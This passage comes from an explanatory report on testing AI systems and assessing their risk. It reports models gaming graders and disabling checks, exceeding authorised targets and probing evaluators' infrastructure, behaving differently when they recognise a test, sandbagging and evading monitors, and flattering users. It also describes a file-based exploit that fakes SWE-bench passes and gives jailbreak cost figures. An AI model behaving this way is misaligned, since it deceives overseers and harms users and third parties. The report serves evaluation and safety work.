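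Pérez-Acle published a more careful result of this kind in November 2026. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. One rule forbids a certain action. Pérez-Acle proves that running the programs will eventually expose every violation, but that no checkable rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no others. His example is a program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. But it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century.

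This is an exact version of Dijkstra's remark, with two qualifications that Vassilev's theorem lacks. First, if the rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can always decide correctly, but for some programs any gatekeeper that is never wrong needs about as long as it would take to run them for all T steps. Second, a gatekeeper can be perfectly safe by approving only programs of a simple, recognisable form, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

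Pérez-Acle also ran simulations to compare how tests perform on random programs and on programs written to defeat them. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit judged all of these correctly, but every faster gatekeeper failed on the program written against it, at every time limit he tried. A short test can therefore be almost perfect on random programs and still fail on one written by someone who knows how the test works. These results are for programs on an idealised computer, so they don't give a failure rate for prompts or commercial AI systems.

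He therefore advises owners to enforce rules of the form "never do X" while the system runs, because such rules are hard to certify by inspection. For example, once the retailer's planned database rule is in place, no prompt will get the assistant to read another customer's record there. Testers then have to check that rule, which is a much smaller job than checking every sentence a customer might type.

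Vassilev's recommendations, as NIST reports them, are sensible even though his theorem doesn't support them. Red teams should constantly try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do. Developers should keep updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams find. Organisations should assume that some attack will eventually succeed, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. All three recommendations follow from AISI's record and from the fact that repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely.

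Vassilev describes the aim as making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford. FAR.AI's test suggests that some developers are much closer to this than others. With its method, finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas more than $14,200 of searching found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's project page, gives a cost of only $24 for Grok's weakest domain. These figures are rough measures of difficulty for somebody with FAR.AI's tools, not market prices. They also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker pays almost nothing, as in AISI's ten-minute case, and an attacker who can't afford to break one company's model can switch to another that costs less to break.

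## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

The calculations so far assume that testers measure the right property and that the system will behave the same way in use. Often at least one of these assumptions is wrong. A test can measure something other than the skill or restraint its designers had in mind, a model may act differently when it detects a test, and the owner may change the system afterwards. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but corrects none of these errors.

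### High scores without the work

Most agent benchmarks rely on automatic graders, which check for a sign of success, such as a passing software test. An agent that produces this sign without completing the task gets the same score as one that completes it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how easily an agent could do this. The UC Berkeley team built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. BenchJack maps how the benchmark runs and where its grader handles material that the agent controls. It then searches for eight known kinds of flaw, such as answers stored where the agent can read them, and writes an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

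BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten popular benchmarks it attacked, and nine of the exploits got near-perfect scores. The exploit for AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, succeeded on fewer than 90% of them. The audit listed 219 distinct flaws.

A nine-line file is enough for an agent to pass SWE-bench Verified without fixing any bugs. The benchmark gives an agent 500 real bug reports from software projects. The agent submits a fix for each one, and the benchmark runs the project's tests in the same container as the fix. Before running them, it restores the official test files but leaves any new files in place. The agent can therefore add a file with a name that the testing software loads automatically, and this file rewrites every result as a pass.

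One round of patches blocked almost all the original exploits, but new BenchJack attacks on the patched benchmarks showed that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. An owner who reran only the original exploits would have thought the benchmark sound. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to their design. For example, a patch cannot separate the agent from the grader if both run in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit two of them.

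This study shows what an agent could do if somebody set it to cheat. To find out how often models cheat without being told to, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes this search and defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task intends.

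| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed more recent versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

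Cheating at these rates would hardly change a model's score on the first two benchmarks, but other evaluators have found much higher rates. Wang and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which saw two models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' change histories, and its score falls to about 61% without them.

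AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whereas CAISI counted successes. AISI gave models hacking tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules, and used an AI monitor to flag actions that broke them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs. AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

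AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did find one, in an experiment mentioned in CAISI's *Background*. They built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and the more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may be compatible, since an agent can score on an impossible task only by cheating, but they don't support a simple forecast of how often the next generation of models will cheat.

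Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is, which misleads a buyer who wants working software. In an evaluation of a dangerous skill, cheating is a safer error because evaluators will overestimate the danger. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, has the opposite effect and can undermine a finding that the model lacks the skill.

Evaluators can close many of the loopholes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes changes to the tasks, such as deleting leftover files that reveal the solution and scoring code with extra tests hidden from the agent. CAISI also rewrote its rules after finding that some were missing and others were too broad. For example, its old prompt for CVE-Bench banned looking up additional information, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new rules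 allow this and ban only looking up analyses or exploits of the vulnerability. CAISI now runs coding evaluations entirely offline, and on security tasks it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Each restriction makes cheating harder but also makes the test less like ordinary use, where programmers have internet access.

People still have to read the transcripts to check for cheating. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It found that asking the models can't replace this review, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

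### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model distinguishes tests from real use. It becomes a problem for testers if the model also behaves differently as a result. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a better safety result than its behaviour in use would justify. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may behave recklessly in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

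In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on a training method meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning can reduce covert actions in evaluations of this kind, and that removing it can increase them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better, though a thirtyfold drop is hard to attribute to that alone.

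More recently, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

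Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, because a model that can't tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the transcripts used. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The study doesn't show whether any model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

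A model could make test results misleading even if it recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, both rates within the range that Li and colleagues measured. It then misbehaves in 1% of test conversations (20% × 5%) and 4% of real ones (80% × 5%), so testing would underestimate the problem by a factor of four.

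A model's answers may not reveal that it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with downloadable weights. Each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) could be used to distinguish tests from real conversations at better than chance. Yet on prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The strength of the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models tended to mention tests more.

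The system cards of 2026 show developers facing the same difficulty. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations less than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic added that other analysis suggested the model could often still recognise them, so the lower figure is weak evidence that it was less aware of being tested. In May, Anthropic reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.8. In its June system cards, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of awareness, which it did not always put into words, and that Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more than earlier models.

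OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the hardest of these cases to interpret. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warned that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than Sol did. In a hypothetical case, if the share of tests a model recognised rose from 60% to 80%, the misbehaviour seen in tests could fall from 2% to 1%, with no change in what the model does when it thinks a conversation is real. Nothing suggests that this explains Astra's whole improvement. But comparing two models' test results is only safe if they recognise tests about equally often, and Astra apparently recognises them more often than Sol.

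Evaluators disagree about how serious this already is. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluations so often. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness of being tested, and that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family and may share its assumptions. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that, for Opus 4.6, awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much. A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, so awareness by itself doesn't invalidate a result.

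The most direct check is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, the original test result is more believable. Only people with access to the model's internals can do this, which for most commercial models means the developer. Customers and outside testers have to rely on the developer's account or make their tests harder to recognise.

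### Changes after the test

Even when a model behaves consistently and a test is accurate, the result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. For example, testers might find no way to make the retailer's support assistant leak customer records. If the marketing department then edits its instructions to make it more forthcoming, it could start reading out details it used to withhold. Engineers might give it a tool for issuing refunds, which creates a way to lose money that earlier tests didn't cover. Somebody might connect it to product reviews, where a stranger can plant instructions for it to follow. The outside developer may also replace the underlying model, which changes the system without any action by the retailer's staff.

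Software engineers handle changes with regression testing, rerunning old tests on the new version to see whether anything has stopped working. If the retailer reruns the leak tests after the model changes, it regains its evidence about leaks but gets none about refunds, which the old tests didn't cover. When it adds a tool or a data source, it needs new tests as well.

A single rerun may also pass by luck. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This is affordable when a program can grade the answers but very expensive when experts have to. Many owners will therefore have to choose which tests to repeat in full.

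Incidents are a good source of regression tests. OpenAI built an evaluation after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the runs. OpenAI can run the same evaluation on every later model. But if a developer trains against such a test, its models may learn to stay within the authorised target in that kind of scenario without becoming more careful in general.

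### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows that a change can pass a series of tests when none of them measures the property that goes wrong. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

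OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. This one combined several changes intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which reward signals score the model's answers. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to contribute to it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

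The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which can block a release, concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, a small number of real users tried the new model, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it.
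- In hands-on sessions, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release evaluations tracked it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Managers had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease, and they went with the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

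The A/B test was the only check that used real people in real conversations, and its results favoured the faulty model. Users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model could raise the scores that OpenAI was using to look for faults. More users would have made the misleading result look more certain. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test, so the model had partly been trained to do well on the test.

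The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The sycophantic model had been in use for about five days, in a product that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says had 500 million users a week.

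OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates and to add sycophancy to its release evaluations. It also promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. That last promise is probably the most important, because the only warning OpenAI had before release came from people who couldn't yet explain what they had noticed.

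### Realistic tests, staged release and repeated testing

If a model recognises artificial tests, testers can make them more like real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments, as well as in the simulated coding tasks. Testers can also take real conversations, delete the last answer and have the new model write it again. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages, but the model that wrote the remaining ones still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, but a developer won't have suitable ones if the new model behaves very differently from its predecessors.

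Testing an agent under realistic conditions also adds risk. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's report on two hacking exercises that it ran in late July with safety filters switched off. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm. A sealed environment would have prevented these actions but would have been less like the internet that agents would encounter in use.

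In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This avoids the artificial conditions of testing and can reveal failures too rare for any laboratory test to find. Releasing to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have reached five million people, so a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would have affected about 50 of them. Whether anyone notices the fault depends on what the developer monitors. Some harms, such as growing emotional reliance, may take longer to appear than the stage lasts, and an attacker who finds a weakness early can conceal it until everyone has the new version. The first users are also exposed to any harm from faults the tests missed.

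Repeated testing limits how long an outdated result can mislead anyone. It works best when the owner knows that something has changed, but a customer who rents a model from another company may not know. Even when repeated on a fixed schedule, old tests cover only failures that somebody has already thought of, and they become less useful as questions and answers spread online. CAISI mentions that when the testing company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance dropped by about 15%. OpenAI's sycophancy evaluation should catch another model that flatters its users, but the company may again depend on a tester's feeling that something is slightly off to detect the next unwelcome trait.

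## Using risk assessment to choose tests and interpret results

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no release test for it. Any organisation can think of more failures than it can test for, so it has to decide which ones to test for, how much effort to put into each test, and what result would be good enough to go ahead. Risk assessors make these decisions by starting from the harm and working back to the test.

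### From the people affected to the person who accepts the risk

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to read its suppliers' invoices and pay them. A risk assessment would go roughly like this:

1. List the assets and people that the system could harm. These include the wholesaler's money, the suppliers' bank details, and small suppliers who can't wait for a late payment.
2. Build a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, what they want, what access and resources they have, and which route they would probably take. A fraudster might hide instructions in an invoice. An employee might change a supplier's account number. The agent might simply misread an amount.
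3. Estimate how likely each of these events is over a stated period, using past records, test results and experience with similar systems.
4. Estimate the severity separately. It depends on how much money or how many people are involved, and on whether anyone can undo the damage.
5. Work out how far the existing safeguards reduce the likelihood or the severity. The bank may check that the account name matches the payee, for example. The assessor should also ask whether one event could defeat several safeguards at once.
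6. Describe the residual risk in terms that a manager can act on, such as the expected loss per month and the largest plausible loss.
7. Take it to someone with the authority to accept it, pay to reduce it, or cancel the project.

The person who accepts the risk should be accountable for the losses, which usually rules out the engineer who built the agent. A finance director can accept a risk to the wholesaler's own money, but is less entitled to accept one on behalf of suppliers who were never asked.

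NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups this work under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, including who may accept which risks, and applies across the other three. Map covers establishing the system's purpose, setting and affected people, and identifying the risks. Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and includes most testing. Manage covers ranking the risks, deciding whether to go ahead, assigning people and money to deal with them, and preparing for incidents.

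Under the framework, organisations should start by measuring the most significant risks identified in Map, and document any that they can't or won't measure. Without that record, a reader of the test report could mistake the absence of bad results for safety when the risk was never tested. Testing can also reveal risks that were missed in Map. If a red teamer finds that the agent obeys instructions in an invoice's small print, the wholesaler has to return to Map and add that risk.

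### One failure rate in two deployments

Suppose tests show that a model misreads one invoice in 1,000. A wholesaler that handles 2,000 invoices a month is considering two uses for the model. It could draft replies to suppliers' questions about their invoices, with a clerk checking each reply before sending it, or it could pay the invoices itself. Assume that the clerk catches nine errors in ten, that correcting a wrong reply costs $50, and that the wholesaler loses an average of $2,000 on each wrong payment after recovering what it can.

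| | Drafting aid | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misread invoices per month | 2 | 2 |
| Errors that get out per month | 0.2 | 2 |
| Loss per error | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $10 | $4,000 |

The model and its test result are the same, but the expected loss is 400 times higher for the payment agent, so a manager could reasonably approve the drafting aid and refuse the payment agent.

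The assessment also determines how much testing each use needs. If the wholesaler can tolerate ten bad drafts a month, it needs a failure rate below 0.5%, which by the rule of three takes about 600 trials without a failure to support. If it can tolerate only one wrong payment a year, the limit is one in 24,000, which takes about 72,000 such trials. It may be cheaper to change the design, for instance by limiting the agent to small payments to accounts that a clerk has already approved. A wrong payment then costs less, so the wholesaler can tolerate more of them and needs fewer trials.

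The kind of test differs too. A fraudster gains little from a wrong figure in an email, but has a strong incentive to look for invoices that the payment agent will misread. A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices doesn't show how easily a fraudster could find one that the agent misreads, so the payment agent needs red teaming as well.

Test results change the risk assessment. Suppose the risk register listed the chance of a misreading as one in 10,000, based on the vendor's claim, and the agent then misread four of 2,000 trial invoices. The best estimate is now one in 500, with a 95% range of roughly one in 1,800 to one in 200. The assessor raises the likelihood twentyfold, leaves the severity unchanged, and asks for more tests on whatever the four invoices had in common. A clean result would lower the estimate by an amount that depends on the test's detection power.

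Incidents elsewhere can also change a risk estimate. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Threat models and the red teams that skip them

Cyber red teams can't examine everything in the time they have, so they start from the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams seldom do this. They cite the review of published papers, in which no AI red team reported the groundwork before an attack, and criticism of jailbreak research. The critics say researchers often don't specify the attacker, don't ask whether a web search would turn up the same information, and pursue small gains in attack success rates instead of asking how much harm would follow. The freely available tools encourage this,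 since most are research code that tests the model but not much of the software around it.

Majumdar and colleagues add, citing other researchers, that most AI experts overlook insiders and that most testing is only in English. A team that only typed prompts into the wholesaler's agent would never consider the employee who changes account numbers. Majumdar and colleagues also want the people planning a system to state what it must never be allowed to do.

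This evidence comes mainly from published papers, and it describes the largest developers less well in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes three catastrophes in its threat model for malicious hacking: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI's assessors ask whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. They also consider two threats that testers couldn't study by examining the model alone: users who split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps across several accounts, and criminals who take over a trusted customer's account.

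OpenAI's work on biological weapons shows how a threat model guides the choice of tests. The company assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so all four of its tests of help for novices cover troubleshooting laboratory work. It also expects that an attacker would need tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. Both choices depend on OpenAI being right about what holds novices back. If novices mostly fail for another reason, such as trouble getting materials, even excellent troubleshooting tests would measure the wrong ability. OpenAI showed its detailed scenarios to selected outside experts but doesn't publish them because they could help an attacker, so most readers can't check this part of the reasoning.

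### Capability thresholds and the Critical designation for Astra

Nobody can put a reliable probability on a catastrophic AI-assisted attack. Frontier developers therefore define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Developers can then act on what a model can do without first estimating how often people will try to misuse it.

OpenAI published its first set, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. (Hardened systems are ones whose owners have added protections against attack.) It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only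 a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls and set up monitoring of every use in which the model acted as an agent, including training and testing.

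OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, three sets of results had moved the company from "cannot rule out" to believing that Astra meets the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

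OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, though the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

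Outside testing was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without saying how many, and its published demonstrations cover one unnamed browser and one unnamed operating system. The designation therefore involved some judgement, and OpenAI seems to have leaned towards caution. That is reasonable, because Irregular's failed attempts don't rule out an ability that Astra has shown in other tests.

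A Critical rating requires safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI's staff described the safeguards in an internal report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. The leaders accepted the residual risk on behalf of everyone whose computers Astra might be used to attack, most of whom are not OpenAI's customers.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings for Opus 5.5

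Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 depended largely on comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's evaluations and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Comparing the models saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.5.

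MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and noted how much it relied on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Expert trials are probably better evidence than an automated score, but they are slow and expensive to repeat for every release, which makes it more tempting to compare the new model with the previous one instead.

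Outside testing of Opus 5.5 covered a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it describes the external findings as consistent with its own. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and states that it was gathering evidence about research ability, not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off. The test is useful evidence about the model, but the judgement that Opus 5.5 falls below the threshold is Anthropic's own.

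### Showing that a model can't and showing that a safeguard holds

Refusals count as successes in a test of safeguards, but they can make a test of ability understate what a model knows. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every such answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, which suggests that the low raw score mostly reflected refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Partly because of this result, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, one level below Critical, as a precaution.

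To rule out an ability, evaluators have to get a model's best performance. They switch off filters, use a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, and supply tools and plenty of computing time. Even then, OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Tests can also miss an ability if the model deliberately underperforms, which Astra could do without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

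OpenAI has four tests for Critical ability in biology. Three of them are new and use unpublished laboratory data, so a model can't rely on memorised answers. Astra fell short on all four. It came closest when predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, with a correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

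Testing a safeguard requires switching on every protection and having adversaries try to get through. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI then put mitigations in place.

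The two kinds of evidence also fail in different ways. A published jailbreak for Opus 5.5's biological safeguards would weaken Anthropic's protection against CB-1 misuse but would not affect its CB-2 finding, which is about what the model can do without safeguards. A better way of drawing out the model's abilities could overturn the CB-2 finding even if every filter still worked. Theft is also a danger for a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, since a thief with the weights can remove those safeguards. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved versions and restricts access to them.

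### Likelihoods for harms that have never happened

The main objection to using risk assessment this way is that the likelihoods are guesses. A company can count past payment errors, but there is no record of novices who built a pandemic virus with a chatbot's help. Multiplying an invented probability by a very large number of deaths can produce almost any answer, and a company that wants to release a model can choose a guess that permits it. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Such terms avoid false precision but don't solve the problem, and two readers can take "unlikely" to mean very different odds.

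One reply is to use ranges. The wholesaler's estimate ran from one misreading in 1,800 to one in 200. Both ends are far above its limit of one in 24,000, so it can refuse the payment agent without a more precise estimate. This works when every value in the range leads to the same decision. But for a novel weapon, the range may cover a factor of a thousand and include both acceptable and unacceptable risks.

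Assessors can also bound the worst case. If the bank won't let the agent pay out more than $5,000 a day, the wholesaler can't lose more than that in a day, however likely an error or fraud is. This bound is more dependable than any estimate of likelihood, but somebody has to be able to enforce it. Nobody can cap the damage from a pathogen once it is spreading, for example.

Precautionary thresholds are useful when ranges and bounds don't work. The developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons.

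Security staff often write a small trial exploit to confirm that a weakness is real. Astra completes 2.4% of such tasks in its ordinary configuration and 92% for vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Defenders outside the programme therefore lose most of this help because the ordinary configuration is more cautious.

Setting thresholds still involves guesswork. OpenAI set several of its biological thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the task as difficult. Developers can also change a threshold later. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic changed CB-2 from significant help for attackers in general to the ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card, but thezvi calls it a weakening because the new test is strictly harder to meet.

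He is right that the threshold is harder to meet. Whether it is also worse depends on whether a shortage of top experts is the main obstacle to novel weapons, and thezvi doubts that this shortage is the only thing that matters. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. That decision would have been much harder to defend under the earlier wording.

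## Managing weaknesses that often cannot be patched

A programmer can usually fix a weakness in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out a patch. A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Organisations still handle AI weaknesses with the routine that security teams developed for software: they take in a report, reproduce the problem, rate its severity, fix or contain it, retest the system, and disclose what they found. They first have to decide whether the report describes something they should handle.

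### Vulnerabilities and flaws

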